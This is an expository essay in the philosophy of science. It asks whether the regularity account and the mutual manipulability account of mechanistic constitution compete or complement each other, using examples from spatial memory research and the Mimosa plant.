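# Are regularity and manipulability accounts of mechanistic constitution rivals or complements?

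## What constitution is, and what it would mean for two accounts of it to compete

In the philosophy of science, constitution is the relation between something a system does and the working parts that make up that activity. When a heart pumps blood, the contractions of its muscle cells are components of the pumping, but the colour of the muscle is not. Biologists and neuroscientists often explain what a system does by finding such components and describing how they work together, which philosophers call mechanistic explanation. Philosophers usually write the phenomenon being explained as S's ψ-ing (a system S doing ψ) and a candidate component as X's φ-ing (a part X doing φ).

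The relation is also called constitutive relevance. Krickel (2018), in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, uses "constitution" for the relation between a whole mechanism and its phenomenon, and "constitutive relevance" for the relation between one component and the phenomenon. Harbecke (2014), in *Regularity Constitution and the Location of Mechanistic Levels*, treats the two terms as synonyms, which is harmless as long as the question concerns one component at a time.

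The debate centres on two accounts of this relation. The regularity account, which Jens Harbecke and Mark Couch developed around 2010, holds roughly that a component is a non-redundant element of a condition sufficient for the phenomenon. The mutual manipulability account, from Carl Craver's 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, ties constitution to experiments in which changing the part changes the whole and vice versa. Whether the two compete depends on what each is meant to do, which philosophers also dispute.

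### The case of spatial memory

The standard example is how rodents find their way. In a Morris water maze, a rat swims in a pool of cloudy liquid until it comes upon a platform hidden under the surface, and with practice it learns to head straight there. Craver (2002), in *Interlevel Experiments and Multilevel Mechanisms in the Neuroscience of Memory*, lays out the explanation on four levels:

1. The animal learns and remembers where things are.
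2. Its hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, generates a map of the surroundings.
3. Synapses in the hippocampus, the junctions between nerve cells, undergo long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting increase in strength.
4. NMDA receptors, molecules in the membrane of the receiving cell, open and let calcium in.

The NMDA receptor lets calcium into the receiving cell only when two conditions hold at once. The sending cell must release the transmitter glutamate, which binds to the receptor and exposes a pore. The receiving cell must be electrically active, because otherwise magnesium ions plug the pore. When both conditions hold, the magnesium drifts out, calcium flows in, and a chemical cascade makes the synapse more responsive to later signals. This fits the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that memories form when synapses strengthen between cells active at the same time.

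The evidence linking the levels comes from both recordings and interventions. In the early 1970s O'Keefe and Dostrovsky recorded from the hippocampus while rats moved through a maze, and found cells, now called place cells, that fire in bursts whenever the rat enters a particular place facing a particular way. Later teams recorded from 70 to 150 such cells at once and could predict the animal's path. But recordings alone do not show that the firing contributes to navigation, since some third factor might drive both. So in 1996 several groups intervened on the bottom level by deleting a gene for the NMDA receptor in only one region of the mouse hippocampus. The altered mice swam about at random, while normal mice quickly learned where the platform was. The altered mice's place cells also responded to larger and blurrier areas, and their synapses showed no LTP under normal conditions.

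A deletion like that may harm cells in other ways, and that harm, rather than the missing LTP, might impair learning. In a 1999 experiment, researchers did the opposite and gave adult mice more of a receptor subunit typical of young animals. Their LTP resembled that of young mice, and they learned faster and remembered for longer.

Craver calls the whole explanation a sketch with gaps, and wrote in 2002 that neuroscientists had no consensus on how LTP comes about. The top level is also less clear than it looks. *Reconsidering 'Spatial Memory' and the Morris Water Maze* documents many different answers in the experimental literature about which phenomenon the maze isolates. This matters because something is a component only relative to a particular phenomenon. NMDA receptors can be components of spatial learning without being components of swimming, so any claim of constitution has to specify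 which ψ is at issue.

Scientists state claims about constitution in many ways. Harbecke lists examples from the papers on LTP: one thing "gives rise to" another, "underlies" it, "contributes to" it, "plays a crucial role in" it. He takes all of these phrases to express one relation, and reads the explanation of spatial memory as a conjunction of claims that this relation holds between the levels. Several of the phrases could equally describe causation.

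### Why parts do not cause their wholes

In 1984, the philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished two ways of explaining an event. An etiological explanation cites earlier causes, such as the rat having found the platform yesterday, which is why it knows where the platform is. A constitutive explanation describes what is happening within the event, such as what the rat's hippocampus and synapses are doing as it finds its way. Both kinds need some notion of relevance, because most of what happened yesterday and most of what is going on inside the rat have no bearing on its success.

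Most authors deny that the second kind is just causation at a smaller scale, mainly because causes and effects must be distinct. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich 2021) quotes David Lewis on this point. For Lewis, distinct events must be non-identical and must also not overlap. Speaking a whole sentence, for example, does not cause the speaking of its first half. Likewise, the firing of place cells is part of the rat's navigating, so if the firing caused the navigating, it would have to cause itself along with the rest of the navigating.

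Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, add two arguments. First, if a part and its whole act on each other at the same instant, each seems to need the other to have acted already. Second, causation runs in one direction, as when a virus causes spots but the spots do not cause the infection, whereas dependence between parts and wholes runs both ways. This last argument is the weakest. Schindler (2013), in *Mechanistic explanation*, points out that causal feedback loops also run both ways and that neurobiology is full of them. Craver and Bechtel grant that none of their arguments is decisive.

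Their position is attractive because it can account for cases in which wholes seem to act on their parts. When a man called Hal starts a tennis match, his muscle cells begin to burn more glucose, so his playing seems to affect the cells. Craver and Bechtel split this into two claims. The contraction of Hal's muscles is part of his playing, which is constitution. The contraction also uses up the cells' chemical fuel, and the by-products speed up the breakdown of glucose, which is ordinary causation between parts. Together, these claims explain the case without a cause that runs from the whole to the part. They find the opposite mistake in a cookbook, according to which microwaves make food molecules rub together and so generate heat by friction. The heat consists in the motion of the molecules, so the motion does not generate it.

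Harinen (2014) disputes this separation in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, arguing that an important subset of the relations between mechanistic levels is causal. Still, the non-causal reading is what Krickel calls the standard view. If a component does not cause the phenomenon, we need another account of how it is relevant.

### Ideal interventions and supervenience

Both accounts of constitution developed in a discussion that relies on two technical notions.

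An ideal intervention is a change to one variable, X, that could affect a second variable, Y, only by way of X. The philosopher James Woodward built a theory of causation on this idea: X causes Y if some ideal intervention on X would change Y. The restriction is needed because careless manipulations mislead. A barometer's reading goes along with storms because air pressure drives both. If an experimenter watches the pressure and sets the dial to match, the dial will go on "predicting" storms without causing any. Or suppose a doctor hands out a useless pill and the patients recover because being treated cheers them up. The doctor changed who took the drug, and recovery changed too, but not through the drug. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the conditions that exclude such cases. For I to be an intervention on X with respect to Y:

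- I alone fixes the value of X, overriding X's usual causes;
- I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X (the pill fails here);
- nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X (the pressure-watching experimenter fails here);
- I leaves Y's other causes as they were, apart from those on the path from I through X to Y.

The knockout mice raise the same kind of worry as the pill. If deleting the gene harms cells in some way unrelated to their NMDA receptors, the deletion can affect the animal's behaviour through that harm as well as through the receptors.

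One set of properties supervenes on another when things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a forger who copies a painting down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must have the same colours and shapes as the original, so these supervene on the arrangement of molecules, but it may sell for a different price, so price does not. Philosophers on both sides of the debate about mechanisms accept that what a whole does supervenes on what its organized parts do. If two rats navigate differently in the same surroundings, something inside them differs, though two rats may differ in some molecule and still navigate alike.

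Harbecke thinks supervenience is of little help in explaining constitution, because it relates whole sets of properties, while a claim of constitution links one mechanism to one phenomenon. Supervenience also does not distinguish the parts that matter from those that don't, since a rat's navigation supervenes on everything in the rat taken together. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* records a more general concern, that supervenience may only indicate that one thing determines another, without being the determination itself. Supervenience does imply that a change in the whole always comes with a change in some part, so critics of mutual manipulability have asked how anyone could intervene ideally on a whole with respect to its parts.

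### Definition and test

On one textbook definition, an acid is a substance that gives up hydrogen ions. Acids also turn blue litmus paper red. The first statement defines what an acid is, the second describes a test for one, and the two can disagree. Dry hydrogen chloride gas leaves dry litmus paper blue, and red ink turns it red whether or not the ink is acidic. Chemists still count dry hydrogen chloride as an acid and conclude that the test has limits. The definition helps to explain those limits, since the dye changes colour by taking up hydrogen ions and needs water to do so. A test can have such limits and still be a good test, but a definition that misclassifies a clear case is wrong.

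The same distinction applies to constitution. A definition specifies what makes it true that NMDA-receptor activation is a component of spatial memory, and a test specifies what would count as evidence for it. Harbecke calls these the "definitional question" and the "methodological question". Craver and colleagues make a similar distinction but separate three questions: what the words mean, what evidence suffices, and what features of the world make a component relevant. They think much of the criticism of Craver's work comes from conflating these questions.

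A definition of constitution separates all components from non-components, but a test may work in only one direction, so that passing it shows that something is a component while failing it shows nothing. Baumgartner and Casini (2025) emphasize this point in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*. Neuroscientists want to rule out irrelevant parts as well as identify relevant ones, and a merely sufficient criterion cannot rule anything out.

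It is also not always obvious which of the two an author has offered. Woodward described his theory of causation as an account of what causal claims mean, and denied that it was metaphysics. Michael Strevens replied that giving the meaning of a claim involves giving its truth conditions, and so saying what in the world makes it true. Schindler applies this argument to Craver, claiming that anyone who spells out what "constitutively relevant" means has offered a definition, whatever they call it. The argument has some force, but it applies only to passages that try to give a meaning. It does not apply to a description of how laboratories gather evidence, even if the author also has views about truth conditions.

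### Three ways of being rivals

Two accounts may be rivals because they answer the same question differently. Harbecke presents the regularity account and mutual manipulability this way, as the two main proposals for analysing the notion of constitution, and he judges his own, the regularity account, more powerful. Craver and colleagues deny that the two accounts answer the same question. They say that Craver meant mutual manipulability to answer the question of what counts as evidence for constitution. On that reading, the two accounts don't conflict, just as testing for acid with litmus paper doesn't conflict with explaining acidity in terms of hydrogen ions.

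The two accounts may also be rivals because they give different verdicts on particular cases, as theories of causation do. Suppose a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies. On Woodward's theory, the failure caused the death, because an intervention on the watering would have changed the outcome. On theories that require some physical quantity to pass from cause to effect, the failure did not cause the death, because nothing passed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show that two accounts can conflict even if one of them never tries to reduce causation to something else. One could look for similar cases in which one account of constitution counts a part as a component and the other does not. But different verdicts make two accounts rivals only if both are meant to state what is true of the case. For example, dry hydrogen chloride meets the definition of an acid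 but does not turn litmus red, and this shows only that the test missed an acid.

Two accounts could agree on every case and still conflict about what constitution is. In a familiar philosophical example, all and only creatures with hearts have kidneys, so "has a heart" and "has a kidney" apply to the same animals but describe different organs. Something similar could happen with constitution. Harbecke takes it to hold primarily between types of event, and only derivatively between particular events, such as those in one rat. He contrasts this with Craver's way of speaking, on which a mechanism is a particular event, a thing doing something. If constitution is fundamentally a regularity across many cases, it is hard to see how it could also fundamentally be a fact about what would happen to one system under intervention, even if the two always coincided.

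Two accounts are complements if one supplies the truth conditions and the other the evidence, provided that the truth conditions help to explain why the evidence is good evidence. Litmus is a test for acids because the chemistry of hydrogen ions explains why the paper turns red. Craver and colleagues similarly hold that an adequate theory of what constitutive relevance is should help to explain why neuroscientists' experiments can detect it. If the regularity account is the definition and mutual manipulability is the test, someone has to show why a part that passes the test is likely to be a non-redundant element of a sufficient condition for the phenomenon.

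For the mice without NMDA receptors, we need to settle what makes it true that the receptors are components of spatial memory, whether a regularity, a pattern of dependence under intervention, or something else. We also need to settle whether the mice's random swimming is evidence of that fact or an instance of it.

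## The regularity position: constitution as non-redundant sufficiency

On the regularity account, a pattern across many cases makes NMDA receptors components of long-term potentiation (LTP). When the receptors are active and certain other conditions hold, LTP occurs, but those other conditions are not enough without the receptors. Harbecke and Couch arrived at this idea independently, according to Harbecke's project summary for the German Research Foundation (DFG), *The properties of mechanistic constitution*.

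Harbecke and Couch both drew on the philosopher J. L. Mackie's theory of causation. Suppose a short circuit burns down a house. The short circuit would not have started the fire without oxygen and something to burn, and these would not have started it without the short circuit. Together they were sufficient for a fire, but they were not necessary, since an overturned lantern could also have started one. Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition, which is an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Harbecke and Couch apply this structure to parts and wholes instead of causes and effects.

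### Harbecke's three clauses

Harbecke defines constitution as a relation between types. He treats a type as a set of individuals, and the only individuals he admits are regions of space and time. Instead of saying that a receptor is active, he says that a region hosts an active receptor. A type φ constitutes a type ψ if and only if:

- (i) φ belongs to a minimally sufficient condition for ψ, written φX₁, where X₁ stands for the other types in the condition;
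- (ii) φX₁ is one of a set of alternatives, φX₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ … ∨ Xₙ (read ∨ as "or"), each of them minimally sufficient for ψ, and the set as a whole is minimally necessary for ψ;
- (iii) whenever φ and X₁ occur together, (a) their instances are part of an instance of ψ, and (b) that instance of ψ is in turn part of the whole that their instances add up to.

Clause (i) has to require more than sufficiency. If certain processes in the hippocampus guarantee that a rat forms a spatial memory, then those processes together with brown fur guarantee it too. This combination is not minimal, because the processes guarantee the memory without the fur, so the fur does not count as a constituent. Since φ is usually only one of several types in a minimally sufficient condition, Harbecke says that the definition primarily captures partial constitution. Complete constitution is the limiting case in which the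 condition includes every type that constitutes the phenomenon on a given level.

As Harbecke (2018) explains in *Two challenges for a boolean approach to constitutive inference*, clause (ii) allows different mechanisms to constitute the same phenomenon. A set of alternatives is necessary for ψ if ψ never occurs without at least one of them, and minimally necessary if removing any one alternative would leave some cases of ψ in which none of the others occurs.

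The clause also excludes some types that clause (i) lets in. Suppose that extra blood reaches part of the hippocampus only when the full mechanism for spatial memory is running, though not every time it runs. The extra blood is then sufficient for the memory, and trivially minimal, since the condition has only one element. But the mechanism already covers every case in which the blood flow increases, so the blood flow can be dropped from the list without leaving any case uncovered. Dropping the mechanism instead would leave out the cases in which it runs without the extra blood. The blood flow therefore does not constitute the memory.

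Clauses (i) and (ii) could describe causes as well as components. For example, the rat's discovery of the platform yesterday may be a non-redundant element of a condition sufficient for its success today. But that discovery is not part of today's swim, so clause (iii)(a) excludes it.

Without such information about parts or levels, regularities do not distinguish constitution from causation. In *Uncovering Constitutive-Mechanistic Models in the Cognitive and Biological Sciences*, Mierau, Harbecke and Schmidt ran existing software for finding causal regularities on yes-or-no data about an invented mechanism with ten factors on two levels. One program returned 160 models, none of which gave both the causal and the constitutive relations of the factors, even though the researchers had entered an ordering that kept higher-level factors from counting as causes of lower-level ones. They conclude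 that a method for finding mechanisms generally needs prior information about which factors belong to which level.

Clause (iii)(b) prevents a phenomenon from extending beyond its mechanism. Harbecke thinks it would be strange if the neural mechanism of learning occurred and some of the learning took place outside the rat. If learning extends outside the rat, some of its mechanism must also be outside it.

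Together, (a) and (b) require the mechanism and the phenomenon to fill exactly the same region. This seems hard to combine with minimality, since living tissue is full of idle molecules and the non-redundant parts alone would not fill the region. Harbecke's unusual choice of individuals may help, because a region that hosts an active receptor can be larger than the receptor. But he does not specify how large the region should be, and if any surrounding region will do, the part-whole clause becomes rather easy to satisfy.

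### Spatial memory as a formula

To apply the definition to the rat, Harbecke labels the four levels F (NMDA-receptor activation), G (LTP), H (the spatial map) and I (spatial memory). He then expresses the explanation as a conjunction, with ∧ for "and":

(FX₁ ∨ Y₁ ⇒c G) ∧ (GX₂ ∨ Y₂ ⇒c H) ∧ (HX₃ ∨ Y₃ ⇒c I)

The arrow ⇒c abbreviates the three clauses of the definition. Each X stands for whatever else the condition has to include, and each Y for any alternative conditions. So the first bracket means that receptor activation, together with certain other types, is minimally sufficient for LTP in the same place and at the same time, and that LTP may also occur in other ways.

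Harbecke calls this formula cautious, because neuroscientists can accept it before they know what the Xs and Ys are. If they later discover that two further types, F₁ and F₂, belong to the condition for LTP, they can replace FX₁ with FF₁F₂X₁′, where X₁′ stands for whatever remains unknown. If nothing remains unknown, they can drop X₁′. This is a strength of the account, because it gives a precise meaning to an explanation that its proponents regard as a sketch with gaps.

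The formula does not include the claim that receptor activation constitutes spatial memory, nor does this follow from the three brackets. Harbecke notes that constitution is not obviously transitive, because minimal sufficiency is not. If F and X₁ guarantee G, and G and X₂ guarantee H, then F, X₁ and X₂ together guarantee H. But X₁ and X₂ might already guarantee H by another route, and then F would be redundant for H, though not for G. On this account, neuroscientists cannot establish that NMDA receptors are components of spatial memory just by linking each level to the next. They also need evidence that connects the receptors directly to the memory, such as the swimming of the mice whose receptor gene had been deleted.

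### Identity and alternative realizers

Suppose that FF₁F₂ is a complete, minimally sufficient condition for LTP. For Harbecke, whether LTP is identical to FF₁F₂ then depends on whether Y₁ contains any alternatives. If there are none, LTP and FF₁F₂ occur in exactly the same cases, each constitutes the other, and Harbecke concludes that they are the same type. If there is an alternative, LTP sometimes occurs without FF₁F₂, and the two are distinct. The definition thus makes it an empirical question whether a higher-level phenomenon reduces to its mechanism.

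In this case there is an alternative. Harbecke cites Grover and Teyler (1992) for a form of LTP that does not involve NMDA receptors, and he locates it in area CA3 of the hippocampus. The title of their paper locates it in the neighbouring area CA1. The difference matters because Harbecke sometimes describes G as LTP in the hippocampus generally and sometimes as LTP in CA1 cells. A finding from CA1 supplies an alternative on either description, whereas one from CA3 would be irrelevant if G is restricted to CA1.

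Receptor activation still constitutes LTP, because it only has to belong to one of the alternatives. Observing some remaining LTP after blocking the receptors is therefore consistent with the claim of constitution. The remaining LTP is evidence that Y₁ is not empty, and so that LTP is not identical to any one of its mechanisms.

Harbecke also uses alternative mechanisms to distinguish levels. Two types that constitute each other belong to the same level, but if LTP has several possible mechanisms, it belongs to a higher level than the types that make up those mechanisms. The size of the things involved doesn't affect their level.

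To infer that two types are identical because they always occur together, we need a further premise. David Lewis held that two types are identical only if they coincide in every possible world. Harbecke follows D. H. Mellor, who held that they are identical if the laws of nature make them coincide. Harbecke argues that scientists have access only to our world, so by Lewis's standard they could never discover that water is H₂O.

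The apparent counterexample of hearts and kidneys has less force when the individuals are regions, because the region that a heart fills hosts a heart and no kidney. Hosting a heart and hosting a kidney are therefore different types.

### What constitution is, and how to find it

Besides the definitional and methodological questions, Harbecke separates four others about mechanistic explanation:

- The integrative question: do two mechanisms from accepted explanations belong to the same level?
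- The comparative question: how do mechanistic explanations relate to particular scientific methods, such as mathematical modelling and curve fitting?
- The simplification question: which higher-level terms should remain in a finished explanation?
- The ontological question: what in the world do terms from different levels refer to?

The three clauses answer the definitional question. Harbecke supports the distinction between definition and method with an analogy to causation, where philosophers might agree that causes are INUS conditions and still not know how to find any. His answer to the methodological question is a separate set of difference tests, which compare situations that are alike except for the factor under investigation. He still sees the two questions as related, and holds in the project summary that any model of neurobiological explanation should be combinable with rules for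 discovering instances of it.

Several features make the regularity account look like a definition. It concerns types of events, and Harbecke argues that science is typically interested in types rather than particular events.

The account is also almost wholly extensional, meaning that it depends on which types occur in which regions. Harbecke says that the only notion it leaves undefined is that of a part in space and time. The account needs no notion of intervention, and one can understand it without first understanding causation.

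Parthood may not be the only exception. Suppose that the last ten rats of some breed all happen to form spatial memories whenever a certain harmless molecule is present in their brains. That coincidence should not make the molecule a component. To exclude the molecule, the account has to require that the regularity be lawful, and Harbecke already appeals to laws of nature when he infers that two types are identical. The account therefore needs an explanation of what makes a regularity lawful, even if it can do without interventions.

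Harbecke also defends the deterministic form of the definition. He thinks cognitive scientists assume that a cognitive phenomenon cannot occur without its neural mechanism and must occur when the mechanism is in place. One of his examples, from research on social conformity, fits this assumption poorly. Domes and colleagues gave people either the hormone oxytocin or a placebo through the nose, then scanned their brains. According to the title of their 2007 paper, oxytocin "attenuates" the response of the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, to emotional faces. Harbecke presents the result as a type of activation that was present in one group and absent in the other, though he acknowledges that the data were statistical.

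Mierau and colleagues are more guarded, writing that constitution in the cognitive and biological sciences "often satisfies the conditions of a regularity". That is enough to justify looking for regularities in yes-or-no data, but not to define constitution as a regularity, because a definition has to cover every case.

### Why Harbecke prefers it to mutual manipulability

Harbecke presents mutual manipulability as a rival definition, quoting three conditions from Craver's 2007 book: x is part of y, some change to x's φ-ing changes y's ψ-ing, and some change to y's ψ-ing changes x's φ-ing. Harbecke introduces them with "if, and only if", which makes them a definition of the same relation that he defines. Kaiser also groups the two proposals together in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, listing INUS conditions and mutual manipulability among the criteria for deciding what belongs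 to a mechanism, although such a criterion could be either a definition or a test.

He prefers the regularity account mainly because mutual manipulability relies on ideal interventions, which he thinks are not generally available between a whole and its parts. The regularity account avoids this difficulty because its definition does not mention interventions. This is a strong reason to prefer it if Craver was defining constitution. If Craver was describing how scientists gather evidence for constitution, the difficulty raises a problem about that evidence and leaves open what constitution is.

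The regularity account gains less of an advantage from being about types, because Harbecke grants that Craver's conditions can also be read as connecting types, provided that regular dependencies between the types underlie the changes.

The regularity account's more distinctive advantage is its list of alternative conditions, which yields a rule for when a phenomenon is identical to its mechanism and a way to tell levels apart. Craver's three conditions include nothing equivalent. Two laboratories could agree that changing the receptors changes LTP, and that inducing LTP changes the receptors, without settling whether LTP can occur in some other way.

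### Couch's version

Couch begins *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance* with the problem of sorting the parts of a system. The human eye contains light-sensitive receptors, a lens, and waste products that float in its fluid. The receptors, unlike the waste products, contribute to telling colours apart. The lens adjusts the light that reaches the receptors, but an explanation of how the eye picks up information from light can omit the lens.

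Couch proposes that the relevant parts are "inus components". An inus component is not sufficient for the capacity by itself, but it is a non-redundant part of a mechanism that is sufficient, and other mechanisms could have realized the same capacity. Suppose a structure has parts A, B, C and D, and its capacity on some occasion depends on A, B and C but not on D. Then only A, B and C are relevant, and the mechanism consists of these three parts in their particular organization.

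Couch's definition resembles Harbecke's clause (i), but it applies first to particular occasions, whereas Harbecke begins with the general pattern and derives the particular case from it. When Couch calls a part necessary "in the circumstances", he means that it played an ineliminable role in what actually happened, which is also how he deals with backup parts such as a second kidney. He can therefore say directly what was relevant in one rat on one swim. But he still needs the idea that the mechanism was sufficient for what the rat did, and sufficiency is hard to explain without some general connection between mechanisms and capacities.

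Couch also has no part-whole clause. He distinguishes constitution from causation by saying that the mechanism realizes the capacity, meaning that the two are present at the same time and that the mechanism guarantees the capacity more strongly than a cause guarantees its effect. This definition is simpler than Harbecke's, which appeals to regions and their parts, but it is less informative. Realization is close to the relation that the definition is supposed to explain, so someone puzzled about constitution may be just as puzzled about realization.

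The two accounts also differ over direction. Couch follows Mackie in treating the INUS relation as symmetrical, so if a component is relevant to a capacity, the capacity is also relevant to the component. He notes that this brings him close to Craver, for whom manipulability runs both ways. On Harbecke's definition, two distinct types need not constitute each other, and when a complete mechanism and its phenomenon do constitute each other, they are identical.

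Couch borrows Mackie's structure without Mackie's explanation of what necessity is, and says only that some suitable explanation must exist. He also accepts that, given the deterministic form, a complete mechanistic explanation logically entails the phenomenon. Craver, by contrast, does not think that mechanistic explanations are deductive arguments.

Couch disagrees with Harbecke most sharply about mutual manipulability, which Couch does not regard as a rival definition. He notes that Craver writes about what suffices "to establish" that a part is relevant, and offers a sufficient condition without claiming it is necessary. Couch concludes that mutual manipulability describes evidence for constitutive relevance without explaining what that relevance is, and he reports that Craver confirmed this epistemic reading to him. Couch presents his own definition as the missing account of the relation,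 and thinks Craver's claims about manipulation could usefully supplement it.

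## Mutual manipulability as a definition, and the charge that it asks for impossible interventions

Couch reads mutual manipulability as an account of evidence, but most of Craver's critics read it as a definition of constitutive relevance. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, give the definition this form. X's φ-ing is constitutively relevant to S's ψ-ing if and only if:

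- (i) X and its φ-ing are parts, in space and time, of S and its ψ-ing;
- (ii) some possible ideal intervention on φ with respect to ψ changes ψ;
- (iii) some possible ideal intervention on ψ with respect to φ changes φ.

An experimenter who carries out both interventions shows that both are possible. Showing that a part is irrelevant is harder, because the experimenter must show that no intervention of one of the two kinds is possible, which takes either a long run of failures or a theoretical argument. Failures can also mislead, since an organism may compensate for the loss of a part. Craver therefore assumes that experimenters have prevented such compensation.

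The interventions have to be ideal because Craver wanted a standard for judging explanations. As Baumgartner and Casini point out in their 2025 paper, actual experiments contain errors, and those errors should not carry over into the standard.

### The case for the definition

According to Serban and Holm (2020), in *Constitutive relevance in interlevel experiments*, the account is popular partly because it seems to make sense of how life scientists experiment and reason. Craver, as Krickel notes, distinguishes interference, stimulation and activation experiments, and the research on spatial memory includes all three. Deleting the receptor gene was interference, and adding the juvenile subunit was stimulation. In both, researchers change a part and observe the whole, so these experiments are bottom-up and correspond to condition (ii). In activation experiments, such as the recordings from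 rats in a maze, they set the whole going and observe a part, so these are top-down and correspond to condition (iii).

The definition is also meant to separate components from parts that merely accompany the phenomenon. Baumgartner and Casini's *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* (2017) illustrates this with a cruising car. Easing off the accelerator slows the engine and with it the car, and extra friction on the car makes the engine work harder, so the engine is a component of the cruising. The air conditioning also runs off the engine, but switching it off does not stop the car. Craver calls such a part a sterile effect. His own example of a mere correlate is blood flow in the brain, which increases when people perform cognitive tasks. He excludes it because preventing the increase would not stop people from performing the tasks.

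Other parts pass the bottom-up test but fail the top-down one. If a person's heart stops, she can no longer complete word stems (turning "ele" into "elephant", for example). But Craver classes the heartbeat as a background condition of this ability, on the grounds that one cannot change the heartbeat by changing how the person performs the task. The example is imperfect, since a stressful task may well make the heart beat faster.

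In both cases Craver excludes a part because it fails in one direction, which supports reading his account as "if and only if". But when he states the account, he claims only that success in both directions is enough to establish relevance, and that failure in both directions is enough to establish irrelevance. Baumgartner and Gebharter treat these two claims together as a complete definition, but strictly the claims leave open whether a part that succeeds in only one direction is relevant.

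The definition agrees with the regularity account that a part which never makes a difference to the whole is not a component, a point Baumgartner and Gebharter count among the uncontested features of constitution. Harbecke and Couch capture this by requiring components to be non-redundant elements of a sufficient condition, and Craver by requiring that some change in the part change the whole. Craver's version seems to have a practical advantage, because one could test a single part experimentally without knowing what else the sufficient condition contains.

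### Why a phenomenon seems to allow no ideal intervention

Baumgartner and Gebharter's example is the Mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when something touches them. The folding is the phenomenon, ψ, and it happens because cells in the pulvini, the small swellings that act as leaf joints, suddenly release potassium ions (φ₁). The release lowers the pressure in the cells (φ₂), and their tissue then collapses (φ₃). A chemical that blocks the potassium channels looks like a bottom-up intervention, and a touch on the leaf looks like a top-down one. The potassium release therefore seems to meet Craver's conditions.

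Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that it cannot meet condition (iii):

1. If the potassium release is a component of the folding, there must be an ideal intervention I on ψ with respect to φ₁ that changes φ₁.
2. I causes ψ, because an intervention has to cause a change in its target.
3. ψ supervenes on φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃, so whenever I changes ψ, at least one of these changes too. Call it φⱼ.
4. On Woodward's theory, if manipulating I changes φⱼ, then I is a cause of φⱼ.
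5. So I causes both ψ and φⱼ.

There are three causal structures in which I could cause both:

- (A) I → ψ → φⱼ
- (B) I → φⱼ → ψ
- (C) ψ ← I → φⱼ

Structures (A) and (B) each contain a causal arrow between the phenomenon and one of its components, which conflicts with the standard view that constitution is not causal. Structure (C) has no such arrow, but in both (B) and (C), I reaches φⱼ without going through ψ. An ideal intervention may not do that, which is also why the doctor's useless pill failed.

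The part that changes, φⱼ, might not be the part under test. Suppose something made the leaves fold and lowered the pressure in the cells but left the potassium unchanged. This might count as an ideal intervention on the folding with respect to the potassium. But condition (iii) requires the potassium to change, so the intervention would not help show that the potassium release is a component.

The argument applies to every phenomenon that supervenes on its components and is not causally related to them, not just to the Mimosa's folding. Harbecke says that a phenomenon with only one possible mechanism is identical to that mechanism, but this does not help either. Even if the folding is identical to φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ taken together, it is not identical to φ₁, so a touch that changed both the folding and φ₁ would still reach φ₁ without going through ψ.

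Philosophers call an intervention with structure (C) fat-handed because it changes two things at once. Some interventions are fat-handed only by accident. In an example of Krickel's, someone stops a moving car by hitting it with a huge hammer, which also destroys the windscreen. Using the brakes would have stopped the car without breaking the windscreen. With the Mimosa, a fat-handed intervention is unavoidable, since anything that makes the plant fold has to change something inside it.

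Baumgartner and Gebharter's proof concerns top-down interventions. They allow that ideal interventions on parts may exist, because supervenience lets a part change while the whole stays the same. Baumgartner and Casini reply in their 2017 paper that these interventions don't help Craver, because condition (ii) requires the whole to change as well. They argue that if the potassium release does not cause the folding, a chemical that changes both must do so by two routes. In that case, no part of any mechanism satisfies either condition.

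This extension is harder to accept. The channel blocker is most naturally described as preventing the folding by preventing the release of potassium, not as doing two things side by side. Baumgartner and Casini count two routes because the release and the folding are different variables and neither causes the other. Woodward objects to calling the blocker a "common cause". He argues that it should be possible to fix the two effects of a common cause independently, which is impossible for a whole and the parts on which it supervenes. In 2025 Baumgartner and Casini answered that the label does not matter, since the argument requires only the two different paths.

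With that answer, the argument still follows from Woodward's original definitions. But the rule against bypassing routes was meant for cases like the pill, in which the two routes can be separated. Since the folding cannot be separated from the processes in the cells, it is reasonable to ask whether the rule should apply to them.

### Woodward's looser notion of intervention

Woodward came to the same question through a different debate about whether properties that supervene on others can cause anything. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, argues that those who deny this make mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed when testing a causal claim. Nobody can heat a gas without changing how its molecules move, for example, but heating a gas in a sealed container still raises its pressure. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*,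 adds that if interventions on a higher-level variable had to leave its lower-level realizers unchanged, higher-level variables would never cause anything.

Baumgartner and Gebharter reconstruct the revised theory as two changes to the original. First, an intervention on X with respect to Y may now reach Y through X or through a variable related to X by supervenience. Second, someone testing whether X causes Y must still hold other variables fixed, except those related to X or Y by supervenience.

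With the first change, touching the Mimosa counts as an intervention on the folding with respect to the potassium, even though the touch affects the potassium directly. The potassium release can then satisfy all of Craver's conditions. But the same experiments satisfy the revised criterion for causation. An intervention on the folding changes the potassium, and the theory no longer requires the experimenter to hold the plant's other components fixed, so the folding causes the potassium release. By the same reasoning from the bottom up, the release causes the folding. The looser notion of intervention makes Craver's interventions possible, but it turns every case of constitution into a case of mutual causation.

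Baumgartner and Gebharter respond by adding a condition about time. In their version, X causes Y only if some intervention could change X at one time and Y at a later time. The folding overlaps in time with the changes in the cells, so neither causes the other, and Craver's conditions become consistent with the view that constitution is not causal. This works only if one treats the folding as a single undivided event, because the release of potassium at the start presumably causes the position of the leaf at the end. Krickel builds her own definition on this possibility.

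The repaired account also has a problem with evidence. Every intervention that changes both levels is still fat-handed, so the touch alone could explain why the folding and the potassium release occur together. A model in which the potassium release constitutes the folding predicts the same correlations as a model in which outside causes merely affect both. Baumgartner and Gebharter conclude that mutual manipulability by itself is no evidence of constitution.

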